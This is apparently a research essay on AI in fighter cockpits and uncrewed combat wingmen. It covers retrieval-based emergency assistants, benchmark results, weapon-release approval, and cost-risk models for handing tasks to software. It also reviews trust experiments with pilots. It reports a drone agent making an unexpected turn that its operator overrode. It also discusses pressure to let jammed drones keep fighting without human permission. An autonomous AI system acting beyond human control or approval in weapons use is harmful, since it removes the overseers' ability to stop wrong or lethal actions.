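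This division is safe only while the software tracks the right aircraft. When two fighters cross in a dogfight, a sensor can mistake one for the other, and the pilot's approval would then apply to an aircraft he never selected. The approval should lapse whenever the software loses the track or can't tell two aircraft apart, and the weapon should stay locked until the pilot selects a target again. The pilot would lose some shots this way, and a commander who won't accept that loss should state openly how much more risk to friendly aircraft the extra shots are worth.

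## Advice without control: assistants for emergencies and tactical information

In the F-35 test, the software supplied an identification and the pilot decided how to respond. Other assistants also only give advice, for example about a failed hydraulic pump or the position of enemy aircraft. A wrong answer has no effect until the pilot acts on it, which makes advice look like the safest task to hand over. This protection works only if the pilot has the time and the means to discover the error.

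### The Stanford assistant

A warning light often shows that something has failed without showing why. The pilot then has to find the right page in the checklists and manuals while flying the aircraft. Stanford's Intelligent Systems Laboratory built an assistant for this search and tested it with the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School. It runs on an iPad and returns guidance within seconds, according to Beach in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*.

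The researchers first tested the assistant in a full-motion simulator at Stanford, where they could stage rare or cascading failures that would be too dangerous in the air. For the flight tests, 24 pilots from the school, whom FlightGlobal describes as test pilot students, flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two specially written scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The team wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose failures that are hard to interpret. Capt. Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, said the flights also helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next.

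In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them. No paper seems to have appeared since, so the trial doesn't yet show whether the assistant helps. Two European airliner projects have also reported tests but not their results. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes crewed flights with simulated emergencies, and CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a simulator trial whose team was still evaluating the data.

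When the Stanford results appear, their usefulness will depend heavily on how the team paired scenarios with flights. A pilot who meets the same failure twice already knows the answer the second time. If he meets one failure without the assistant and a different one with it, the one with the assistant may be easier. Beach doesn't say whether the team balanced both effects, which it could have done by splitting the 24 pilots into four groups of six and varying which scenario came first and which one included the assistant.

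Two scenarios also cover only two kinds of failure, and the assistant may have given correct advice in both. Testers would have to include bad advice on purpose to learn how pilots cope with it.

### Answering from the manual

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search program finds. Without those documents, the model writes from patterns in its training data and may give a fluent procedure that is for another aircraft or appears in no manual.

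Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, gives the steps in detail for a similar tool named MATE, which answers questions about air combat tactics without an internet connection:

1. Before use, the program cuts the manuals into segments of 1,200 characters. Each overlaps the next by 250, so that a cut is less likely to separate an instruction from its condition.
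2. A second program converts each segment into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the user asks a question, the same program converts the question into 384 numbers.
4. The search compares the question's list, *q*, with each segment's list, *s*, by calculating (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|). The result is the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher value means a closer match.
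5. The five best segments go to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer strictly from them.

Step 5 can drop important text, because five full segments contain 6,000 characters and MATE passes only 4,000 to the model, or about three complete segments. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated MATE's answers to five textbook questions with each of three language models. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. But every pilot gave every model a 3 on the question about one formation's weaknesses, and Dantas suspects that the search had supplied the wrong text. The test was very small, and the pilots were not flying when they took part.

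An emergency makes the search harder, because procedures with similar wording can apply to different situations. The steps for an engine fire on the ground share most of their words with those for an engine fire in flight. The search may therefore rank the wrong procedure first, and the model would then summarise that procedure accurately.

One remedy is to give the assistant data directly from the aircraft. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Stanford laboratory did this in an earlier prototype for a simulated Airbus A320neo. A master warning or a question from the pilot prompts the software to collect flight data and the aircraft's failure messages. It uses them to retrieve ten segments of the manuals, then adds information about the weather and runways at nearby airports. Beach doesn't say whether the iPad in the Learjet received any data from the aircraft.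 If it didn't, the pilot had to describe the failure himself and could have sent the search in the wrong direction.

### Guarding against invented answers

Kochenderfer, who leads the laboratory, said his team worked extensively to reduce invented answers in the version that flew, although Beach doesn't list the measures. In the A320 prototype, Schlichting and colleagues relied on retrieval, on prompts restricted to aviation, and on pilots treating the output as supplementary guidance. Dantas told the models to say when a question fell outside the text. The study tool at the airline KLM's flight school always gives the manual's page number, according to KLM's *Smart flight school thanks to PilotGPT*.

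A page number makes an answer much easier to check, but somebody still has to check it. Likewise, any arrangement that names the pilot as the final safeguard depends on the pilot actually checking.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, without giving them the manual's emergency procedures. The models read instruments and set switches, and the test assumed that someone else was flying. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved every goal without a safety violation in only 72.6 per cent of its runs.

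It was also inconsistent. It succeeded on all three attempts at 39 of the tasks, but in only about 41 per cent of its attempts at the other 34. A pilot who had watched it handle one of those 34 emergencies correctly would have little reason to rely on it the next time. Some of the models' mistakes made sense as general aviation practice but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. Retrieval should reduce such errors, but Yuan and colleagues did not test by how much, and no pilots took part in the study.

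### From a business jet to a fighter

A Learjet is reasonable for testing whether pilots can use a tablet during an emergency. The aircraft moves, radio calls interrupt the pilot, and a pilot who reads for too long neglects flying a real aircraft. A simulator reproduces some of these conditions, but its users know that a mistake won't injure anyone.

The business jet lacks most of the conditions peculiar to a fighter. It has two pilots, so one can fly while the other reads, whereas most fighter pilots fly alone. It doesn't pull the high g that makes it hard to reach for a tablet, and its crew don't come under fire or have to decide whether to eject.

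Some fighter emergencies are also too short for any search. A pilot whose only engine fails just after take-off has to act from memory. The assistant would be more useful once an aircraft is flying steadily with a damaged system and the pilot has to work out what still functions and where to land. All three professional pilots who tried the A320 prototype valued its comparison of nearby airports. Maj. John Alora of the Air Force's joint AI studio with Stanford expects the technology to suit long military missions and airliners, where there is usually more time.

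The three pilots also wanted the software to speak instead of making them type. The Stanford team has since built a version that talks and can process images. In a fighter, speech would free the pilot's eyes and hands but compete with the radio and spoken missile warnings.

### Starsage: a tactical picture from software

Fighter pilots already take advice by radio from air battle managers, controllers who use radar and other sensors to tell them what is around the aircraft. In August 2025, the U.S. Air Force and Navy had pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s get some of this information from Starsage, a program made by the company Raft AI. Starsage takes over a controller's work rather than a crew member's, but the pilot faces the same problem of deciding whether to believe it.

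Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test* describes two exchanges. When pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and reported that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When they later asked about threats, it gave a "picture call", a short summary of enemy formations, and reported one group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask for a person.

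Despite the headline, Starsage gave the pilots information in both exchanges and did not tell them where to fly. Because the sensor feed was simulated, Starsage did not have to work out from conflicting radar returns whether there were five aircraft or six. It had to turn the data into a correct radio call, which is still useful.

The performance claims come from Raft. Its chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said that decisions that used to take minutes now took seconds. Defense and Munitions reports a 99 per cent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds, but doesn't explain what counted as a success. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relays the Fox News account and warns that the extra speed could displace strategic judgement. Neither service seems to have published its own account. The Air Force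 has kept working on the idea. Air Force Materiel Command's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (2026) shows a human air battle manager in a human-machine teaming experiment in Las Vegas in May 2026, but doesn't mention Starsage.

Mishra sees an advantage in giving each pilot their own agent, whereas a human controller serves several pilots. This would certainly reduce waiting. But pilots on the same frequency hear the same picture from a human controller, and one of them may notice a mistake. With private agents, two pilots could receive different pictures and plan around different enemies, unless the agents share their data and everyone hears the important calls.

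She also argued that Starsage would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and a Black Hawk helicopter near Washington. Fox News contrasts this claim with the investigators' finding that the helicopter's crew never heard the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner, because another transmission blocked it. Software speaking over the same busy frequency could also be blocked, so the pilot should have to acknowledge a critical call, as in the British missile-warning storyboard.

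### Two algorithms on the Rafale

On 22 September 2026, the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter. Dassault developed one itself and the other with cortAIx, the AI arm of the electronics company Thales. Satam (2026) reports in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* that Dassault calls them mature enough for future Rafale upgrades but has not disclosed what they do or how it tested them.

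Dassault's algorithms may not be advisory. Dassault says that they serve the crew and belong to an effort to bring "controlled and supervised AI" into the cockpit, but a pilot can supervise software that acts as well as software that advises. The partnership with Thales, which Dassault Aviation (2025) announced the previous November, covers observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control, a range that could include both tidying a radar display and planning an attack. Dassault's flight announcement establishes only that the software has flown.

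### When advice works like a decision

Lautier points out in *Rafale : deux IA françaises ont déjà pris les airs* that an aid soon becomes a burden if the crew has to check every proposal. Whether it still saves time depends on how long the check takes. Suppose that finding a procedure by hand takes 60 seconds, while the assistant answers in 5 and the pilot needs another 20 to compare the answer with the manual and the instruments. The assistant then saves 35 seconds.

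| Time before the pilot must act | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Checked answer, 65 seconds to spare | Procedure found, 30 seconds to spare |
| 40 seconds | Checked answer, 15 seconds to spare | Too late |
| 10 seconds | Answer, but no time to check it | Too late |

The assistant works as its designers promise when the pilot has 40 seconds to act. With only 10 seconds, he can either follow its answer without checking it or ignore it and act from memory. If he follows it, the software has in effect made the decision, even though it is still at level 2 on the PACT scale and he keeps full formal authority.

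A pilot might do better to follow the assistant's advice without checking it, if the assistant is right more often than the pilot's memory and its mistakes are no worse. But then the developers can't count the pilot's review as a safeguard. They should test the advice as strictly as they would test software that carried out the recommended action automatically.

Even a pilot who has time to check a wrong diagnosis may give too little weight to later evidence against it. One of the scenarios for the A320 prototype began with more fuel in one wing than in the other. If the assistant attributes this to uneven consumption, the pilot may open the valve that connects the two sides. If the real cause is a leak, he could then lose fuel from the side that isn't leaking too. He should reconsider when the total falls too fast, but he may explain that away if he has already accepted the diagnosis.

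Retrieval can reinforce a pilot's mistaken diagnosis. If the pilot wrongly believes that a pump has failed and asks about pumps, the search returns accurate passages from the manual that appear to confirm the mistake. Precautions against invented text don't help here, because the passages are real.

Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the prototype's instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not. With only three pilots, the difference may be due to chance. The assistant may also have saved them time searching, or they may have skipped checks that the others made. To distinguish these explanations, a trial has to record not just speed but also whether the diagnosis was right and what the pilot looked at before acting.

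Pilots will find it harder to catch a step the assistant omits than one it gets wrong. In two-thirds of the failed runs that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the models achieved the critical results but left other required conditions unmet. A pilot can check each recommended step against the instruments, find nothing wrong, and still not notice that a step is missing.

But a hurried pilot without an assistant can also open a paper manual at the wrong page or fix on his first guess, and an assistant that suggests a second cause might help him catch the mistake. Designers could have the software name the most likely alternative and the reading that would distinguish the two causes. In the fuel example, the pilot would check whether the total is falling faster than the engines can burn it. The display should show the procedure in the manual's own words, with its title and conditions, instead of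 a summary. The pilot can then see if the page is for a fire on the ground, and a step is much less likely to be missing because he has the whole checklist.

The pilot has no such page for checking a tactical picture. He can compare a picture call with his own radar and ask his wingmen what they see, but he often wants the call because it covers airspace beyond the range of all their sensors. If Starsage reports five aircraft when there are six, he may plan his escape through the airspace where the sixth is.

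## Uncrewed wingmen: how the stakes change when no pilot is aboard

A pilot who plans an escape around a wrong picture call may die, but if software makes the same mistake in an uncrewed aircraft, the air force may lose only the aircraft. Air forces are now buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are uncrewed and fly with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. Saab and Lockheed Martin expect that agents they have tested with a pilot aboard could also fly uncrewed aircraft. An air force may therefore have to decide how much authority to give the same missile-evasion agent in a crewed fighter and in a CCA.

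Roper wanted AI to take risks in cheap uncrewed aircraft and play a supporting role in crewed ones. That is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that losing a drone costs little and that the AI is more likely than the pilot to lose the aircraft.

### The American programme in late 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury into production. It is separately buying the software that flies the missions, so that it can update the software without redesigning the aircraft, as D'Urso (2026) explains in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. In late September the official in charge said the service was close to choosing a software supplier, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

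Anduril's prototype fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in July, and General Atomics' prototype did the same in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) adds that both aircraft will fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December. In the July test, Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot. The Air Force always reserves weapon release for a person, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026).

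Several CCAs flew together for the first time in October and practised tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI, whose software the aircraft used, did not say how many took part or what type they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

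The Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and 500 by 2032. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $996.5 million to start buying them and $1.37 billion for research and development. General Atomics says in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) that it is building the aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans mature.

The Air Force puts the price of an uncrewed wingman at about $20 million without mission equipment, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. Primary Ignition cites an outside estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150, or $30 million each. An earlier target was about a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million according to DonanımHaber's *ABD, 2032'ye kadar 500 otonom savaş uçağı işletecek*.

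No intended loss rate seems to be public. In September, General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, was still wondering whether the next version should be more "attritable" (cheap enough to lose in some numbers) or more capable and expensive. Up to six designs may go forward, and the concept phase could last until May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

The loss rate matters a great deal for a fleet of this size. If 150 drones each flew once a day and 2 per cent of sorties ended in a loss, the Air Force would lose three aircraft on the first day and half the fleet in about five weeks. Anduril hopes to build 150 a year, or about three a week.

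### Giving orders from an F-22

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that General Atomics flies as a stand-in for CCA. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes the flight as a company-funded demonstration focused on the radio links between the aircraft.

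General Atomics and the Air Force paired the F-22 and MQ-20 again at Edwards Air Force Base, in a flight announced in February 2026. By then, autonomy software running on the F-22 had replaced the tablet, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The pilot gave orders through an interface called Bashi. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists orders for tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol (guarding an area against enemy aircraft) and the engagement of an airborne threat.

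The company called the mission "flawless", but The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) notes that the company disclosed no details. A fighter pilot would want to know how long each order took to give, how often the drone misinterpreted one, and what the F-22 pilot neglected while directing it.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a real CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A. The pilot sent broad instructions and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. This test was closer to how pilots would use CCAs in combat, although the tasks were simulated and the pilot directed only one drone.

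### From pilot to "dog handler"

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, had the job of flying the YFQ-42A remotely if its software needed overriding. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he writes that a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler".

The software's first task in live flight was a simple one, to hold a height and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he sent the aircraft to a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

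Search nevertheless argues that pilots should stop treating every surprise as a fault. A surprise from an ordinary autopilot usually means something is broken. But the main reason to have a learned agent is that it can find solutions nobody foresaw, and a pilot who cancels its every unfamiliar move gives that up. Search wants the Air Force to write a single manual for all aircraft types that teaches operators to judge a surprise on its merits.

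He also wants the manual to rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A human pilot can easily adjust when one corner of a patrol area closes, but an agent may start cutting across the area to cover more ground. An agent trained for attacks in a rectangular area may perform better on a different mission in another rectangle than on the same mission in an irregular shape. Developers could use simulators to map where the agent is reliable, and operators could then compare the day's conditions with those it trained in.

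This would help before take-off, but judging a surprise in flight takes attention. In Search's own example, he had one aircraft to watch, a simple task and an expert on call, and he still sensibly overrode it. A fighter pilot with several drones and an approaching enemy will have less time to decide whether an unexpected turn is a good move. It would be safer to enforce a few hard limits in software, such as minimum separation from other aircraft, and allow the agent to act unexpectedly only within them.

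### What changes when the cockpit is empty

If a missile-evasion agent turns a crewed fighter the wrong way, the pilot may die, or eject and be captured. A drone has nobody aboard for the same mistake to harm. A commander can therefore send a drone ahead to draw fire when sending a pilot would be hard to justify.

The fighter is also harder to replace. In its latest report to Congress, the U.S. Air Force described only a "theoretical potential" to reach its goal of 1,509 fighters in combat units by 2035, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. An air force may lose more than the purchase price when it loses a fighter, because it can't get another one quickly.

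An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, as vg.hu's *Egy korszak vége* points out. In a crewed fighter, an agent has to stay within the g-forces the pilot can withstand, even when a harder turn would give a better chance of escape. At 300 metres per second, a level turn has a radius of about 1,030 metres at 9 g and about 770 metres at 12 g. But a drone needs a stronger airframe to turn at 12 g, which offsets some of the savings from leaving out the pilot, so a cheap drone may not turn any harder than a crewed fighter.

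Before a fighter carries a pilot in routine service, the air force needs evidence that the aircraft's software will not kill the pilot. Uncrewed aircraft don't have to meet that requirement, but they still need approval to fly. On a panel reported in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril said assessors rate the airworthiness risk of almost any uncrewed aircraft as high. He expected this to continue until someone writes criteria suited to such aircraft. He also suggested filtering out commands that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state, much as Guardrails does on the X-62A.

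A pilot aboard can feel the aircraft start to behave strangely and take over with a switch and a stick, without a data link. Someone directing a drone sees a delayed and partial picture and has to send a command that an enemy may jam. Older drones respond to a lost link with a fixed set of actions, such as flying home. That is predictable, but it may leave a pilot without the drone he was counting on. An agent that continues the mission may be more useful, but nobody can stop it while the link is down.

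### A rule for handing over a task

These differences can be put into a simple rule. Let *B* be the mission benefit of handing over a task for one sortie, Δ*p* the added probability of losing the aircraft, and *C* the cost of that loss. The pilot should hand the task over when

*B* > Δ*p* × *C*.

In an illustrative case, a fighter is worth $100 million and a drone $25 million. If handing a task to the AI adds one percentage point to the chance of losing the aircraft, the expected cost per sortie is 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million for the fighter, plus a one-point risk to the pilot's life, and $0.25 million for the drone. A task with a benefit of $0.5 million per sortie is therefore worth handing over in the drone but not in the fighter.

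It is better to list the pilot's life separately than to include it in the total as a dollar figure. A value of $10 million would add only $0.1 million to the fighter's cost, treating the aircraft as worth ten times as much as the pilot, while a value of $200 million would add $2 million and dominate the result. Whoever chose the value would in effect decide the outcome, and most readers of the total would not notice.

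The result reverses if the software is safer than the pilot, as Auto GCAS is when a pilot has blacked out in a dive. The higher stakes in a crewed fighter are then a reason to give the software the task. Suppose a system reduces the chance of losing the aircraft by 0.2 percentage points per sortie. On average, it saves $200,000 per sortie on the fighter, as well as reducing the risk to the pilot, but only $50,000 on the drone. If the system costs $100,000 per sortie to install and run, it is worth having in the fighter but not in the drone.

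It is hard for an air force to know which kind of software it has. To be 95 per cent confident that a version loses fewer than one aircraft in 100 sorties, it needs about 300 sorties without a loss. Drones can fly those sorties without risking a pilot, which is a good reason to try an agent in them first. But the results are weaker evidence for a crewed fighter, because the fighter handles differently and its agent has to keep manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can tolerate.

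### How the chance of a takeover changes the result

A pilot who can step in makes imperfect software less dangerous. Let *e* be the chance that the software makes a mistake on one sortie that would destroy the aircraft, *t* the chance that the pilot takes over in time, and *p* the chance that a person doing the task would have lost the aircraft anyway. The added probability of loss is then

Δ*p* = *e* × (1 − *t*) − *p*.

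The table uses illustrative values of 2 per cent for *e* and 0.5 per cent for *p*, with the same two aircraft. For the drone, the assumed alternative is a remote operator who does the task as well as the fighter pilot.

| Chance of taking over in time | Added chance of loss | Cost per sortie on the fighter | Cost per sortie on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 points | $1.5 million and a 1.5-point risk to the pilot | $375,000 |
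| 50% | 0.5 points | $500,000 and a 0.5-point risk to the pilot | $125,000 |
| 75% | None | None | None |
| 90% | 0.3 points lower | Saves $300,000 and reduces the risk to the pilot | Saves $75,000 |

The same software is unacceptable in the first row and an improvement in the last, and which row applies depends on the task. A pilot might catch nearly every mistake in a high-altitude climb but almost none in a close head-on pass.

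The drone and the fighter may also belong in different rows. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can correct the drone, and the agent adds $375,000 to the cost of the sortie. In the fighter, the same agent adds no risk if the pilot catches three in four of its mistakes. With these numbers, handing over the task is easier to justify in the fighter, though one would expect the opposite from the prices alone.

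A commander often has a different choice, between sending the drone and sending the fighter. If the drone's agent loses it on 2 per cent of sorties, the average loss is $500,000 per sortie. If a pilot flies the same mission and loses the fighter on 0.5 per cent of sorties, the average loss is also $500,000, and each loss endangers the pilot's life. The drone can therefore be the better choice even if it is four times as likely to be lost, provided it does the job equally well.

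Interventions can also do harm. If the pilot cancels good manoeuvres because they look strange, the mission benefit shrinks and the chance of loss may not fall at all. A trial therefore has to count unnecessary takeovers as well as timely ones.

### How low are a drone's stakes?

The argument for letting software take more risks in a drone depends on *C* being small, but an accident can do more harm than the loss of the drone. A CCA carries the same kind of missile as a fighter. If it misidentifies a friendly aircraft and someone approves the shot, the people in that aircraft die just as they would if a pilot had fired. For combat identification and weapons, the stakes depend mainly on who could be hit, so the absence of a pilot is a poor reason to relax the rules.

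CCAs also fly close to crewed aircraft. Search writes that an autonomous wingman could save a pilot by distracting an opponent, but could also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. Suppose one drone loss in ten is a collision that also destroys the $100 million fighter it was escorting. The average cost of losing a drone then rises from $25 million to $35 million. Each percentage point added to the chance of losing the drone costs $0.35 million per sortie and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the fighter pilot's risk of a collision.

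The drone may have to cross civil airspace on the way to the fight. Van Timmeren is otherwise enthusiastic about agents that find new tactics, but does not want one to change altitude on its own during an approach, where everyone nearby depends on it following the published procedure. An agent could therefore have a great deal of freedom over the test range but very little on the way there.

One of General Atomics' CCAs crashed in 2026, and the company had to pause testing of the type, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). An accident can delay a whole programme even if the aircraft is cheap.

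Repeated losses also become expensive, even when the pilots are safe. The U.S. Air Force has lost at least 45 MQ-9A Reapers, which are flown by pilots on the ground, in the Middle East, including in operations against Iran that began in February 2026. Defense Daily reports that this left 135, below the minimum requirement of 180, and the production line for that version had already closed. Wilsbach called the Reaper the campaign's "most valuable player", so accepting the losses may have been right. But he also worries about the price of its successor, the MQ-9B, and called having one shot down "a significant loss".

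### The pilot who has to direct them

Each drone also takes some of the attention of the pilot who leads it. Suppose the pilot needs 15 seconds every two minutes to check what a drone is doing and give it an order. One drone then takes an eighth of the pilot's time, and four take half. The drones may also need attention at the same time, when the enemy attacks and the pilot is busiest in the fighter.

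Search says he could manage perhaps hundreds of drones on patrol in fixed areas, but only one if he had to land it with a joystick. He describes a fighter pilot who, while racing to intercept an enemy, can give a drone one instruction every five minutes. At 500 knots, the drone covers about 77 kilometres between instructions, and its software makes most of the decisions in that time. Search's proposed manual would sensibly account for this by rating a task as harder for the agent when the operator has little time to direct it.

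Weapons approval could suffer most. If each drone needs the pilot's approval before it fires, a pilot who is already fighting may have to identify targets for three or four aircraft from sensor images he has had no time to study. He could refuse and lose the shots, or approve them without checking. The Air Force intends neither outcome when it reserves weapon release for a person.

Handing more of the fighter's own work to an AI copilot, the obvious remedy, can increase the risk aboard the fighter. In the earlier example, a pilot who catches 75 per cent of the copilot's dangerous mistakes faces no added risk. If directing drones reduces that to 50 per cent, the same copilot costs $500,000 per sortie and adds half a percentage point to the pilot's risk of death. An air force that considers only the price of the drones will overlook this added cost and risk.

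Lockheed Martin wants single-seat pilots to command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces", its Skunk Works manager told Janes. A good interface would help, and broad orders such as "patrol this area" take less time than steering the drones, but none of the companies has published workload measurements from its F-22 flights. Testers could have the same pilots fly a demanding mission with zero, one, two and four drones, and record which other tasks they do late or miss.

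Someone other than the pilot could direct the drones. In a two-seat fighter, the second crew member could do much of this. An operator in a tanker or on the ground would have more attention to spare but would need a longer link, which may be slower or easier to disrupt. General Atomics has also tried a satellite link, which an F-35 pilot on the ground used to send commands from a tablet to an airborne MQ-20. The link extends the range of control, but the test didn't show whether it would work under jamming.

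### Britain's last crewed fighter?

Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, said in November 2026 that the fighter Britain is developing with Italy and Japan is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". The aircraft, which Britain calls Tempest, has one seat and should enter service by 2035. In Forces News' *Airpower*, Smyth predicts that machines will take over the most dangerous tasks, but says technology must not replace accountability. Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition* reports that he expects uncrewed fighters to begin flying in British airspace in 2027 and wants an operational capability before the end of the decade.

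His forecast is about the aircraft that follows Tempest, so crewed fighters would still fly for decades. Britain's Strategic Defence Review keeps crewed fighters at the centre of the country's air power until AI is reliable enough, and Tempest's designers are allowing for flights without a pilot, according to Ryan (2026), in *RAF's Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet*. Spending plans also favour the crewed aircraft. The RAF's funding up to 2030 includes £8.6 billion for the Tempest programme and £300 million for autonomous combat aircraft, according to vg.hu.

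The British government made a similar prediction in a 1957 white paper, which said guided missiles would replace crewed fighters, and it cancelled several aircraft. The RAF kept buying new crewed fighters for decades. The present case is different, as vg.hu notes, because AI would replace the pilot but not the aircraft. Still, the earlier mistake is a reason not to cancel crewed aircraft until their replacements have been proven in service.

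The best reason to keep crews is that a person aboard can still make decisions when the link fails. He can look at an aircraft that the software can't identify, refuse a shot, or abandon a mission that no longer makes sense. With no one aboard, the air force has to choose whether a drone that loses its link stops fighting or continues without human judgement. Lt. Col. David Dunwoody, who advises Canada's defence department on AI, told the Aerospace America panel that he expects people to give AI more and more control over decades, even if they now intend always to stay involved. Jamming would add to the pressure to give up control, because the useful drones would be those that keep fighting without human permission.

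Even if drones need a human to make some decisions, that person may not have to sit in a fighter. A fighter pilot is close enough to reach the drones over a short link, but is also exposed to the enemy and busy flying. If links to tankers and ground stations prove reliable under attack, the argument for keeping a pilot in the cockpit becomes much weaker. Otherwise, the pilot may be the only person able to stop a drone from firing at the wrong aircraft.

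## Experiments on how people learn when to rely on an AI and when to take over

A pilot who is directing drones or confirming a target's identity can't constantly watch the software flying his own aircraft, so he has to decide how often to check it and when to take the controls. Roper expected pilots to develop an instinct for this. Researchers have tested parts of that idea in jets, simulators and desktop games, usually with small groups of people and seldom with an AI that fails.

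### A second job while software flies

DARPA's ACE programme, which put learned agents on the X-62A, also studied the pilots who would fly with them. DARPA (2023) reports that Air Force test pilots made numerous flights in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses for clues about whether they trusted the AI. In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School ran another trial in simulators, and DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A to study trust.

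The researchers gave the pilot a second job during the dogfight. Javorsek outlines a method in which the pilot acts as mission commander while software does much of the flying, and a tracker on his helmet records where he looks. If he trusts the software, he should spend more time on the wider battle and less on checking the dogfight.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots from the Test Pilot School in nine live-flight scenarios. They recorded when the pilots switched the autonomy off, how the pilots divided their gaze, how hard they worked and how well they managed the mission. The researchers could calculate possible signs of trust during flight, and these agreed with the pilots' own answers to questions about trust.

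But the measurements don't show whether the trust was deserved. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to sort the measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous errors in 100 hours. An alert pilot who catches them all will switch the agent off every 10 hours on average, while an inattentive pilot who catches only two will switch it off every 50. The agent would then score five times as high with the inattentive pilot on Javorsek's proposed measure, hours per disengagement. Testers therefore need a separate record of the agent's errors, and the easiest way to get one is to plant errors deliberately.

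*Automating Flight Control* reports that a safety pilot aboard the L-29 carried out the control inputs that the AI generated. The safety pilot could presumably refuse a dangerous command. A pilot who knows that a colleague is aboard may be more relaxed than one who is alone with an AI.

ACE also partly funded a later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). The combat manoeuvres were real, but the agents were only "simulated to be in control". The pilots did other combat tasks during the manoeuvres, with and without a system that helped them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better overall, reported a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is encouraging, but the extra trust is good only if the autonomy deserved it, and manoeuvres flown by a person probably don't include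 the strange choices of a learned agent, such as the one that lifted the Have Remy crew out of their seats.

An attention aid would also need information about when the pilot can safely look away. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied how a pilot's workload varies with the distance and relative position of the two aircraft while an autonomous pilot flies. If workload peaks as the aircraft pass each other, for example, the display could delay less urgent messages for those few seconds.

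### What pilots say and what they do

Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters in practice. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty U.S. Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four jobs at once on a desktop computer: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching warning lights. They could hand any job to the automation at any time, and the software suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in half of the five-minute trials and 90 per cent in the rest.

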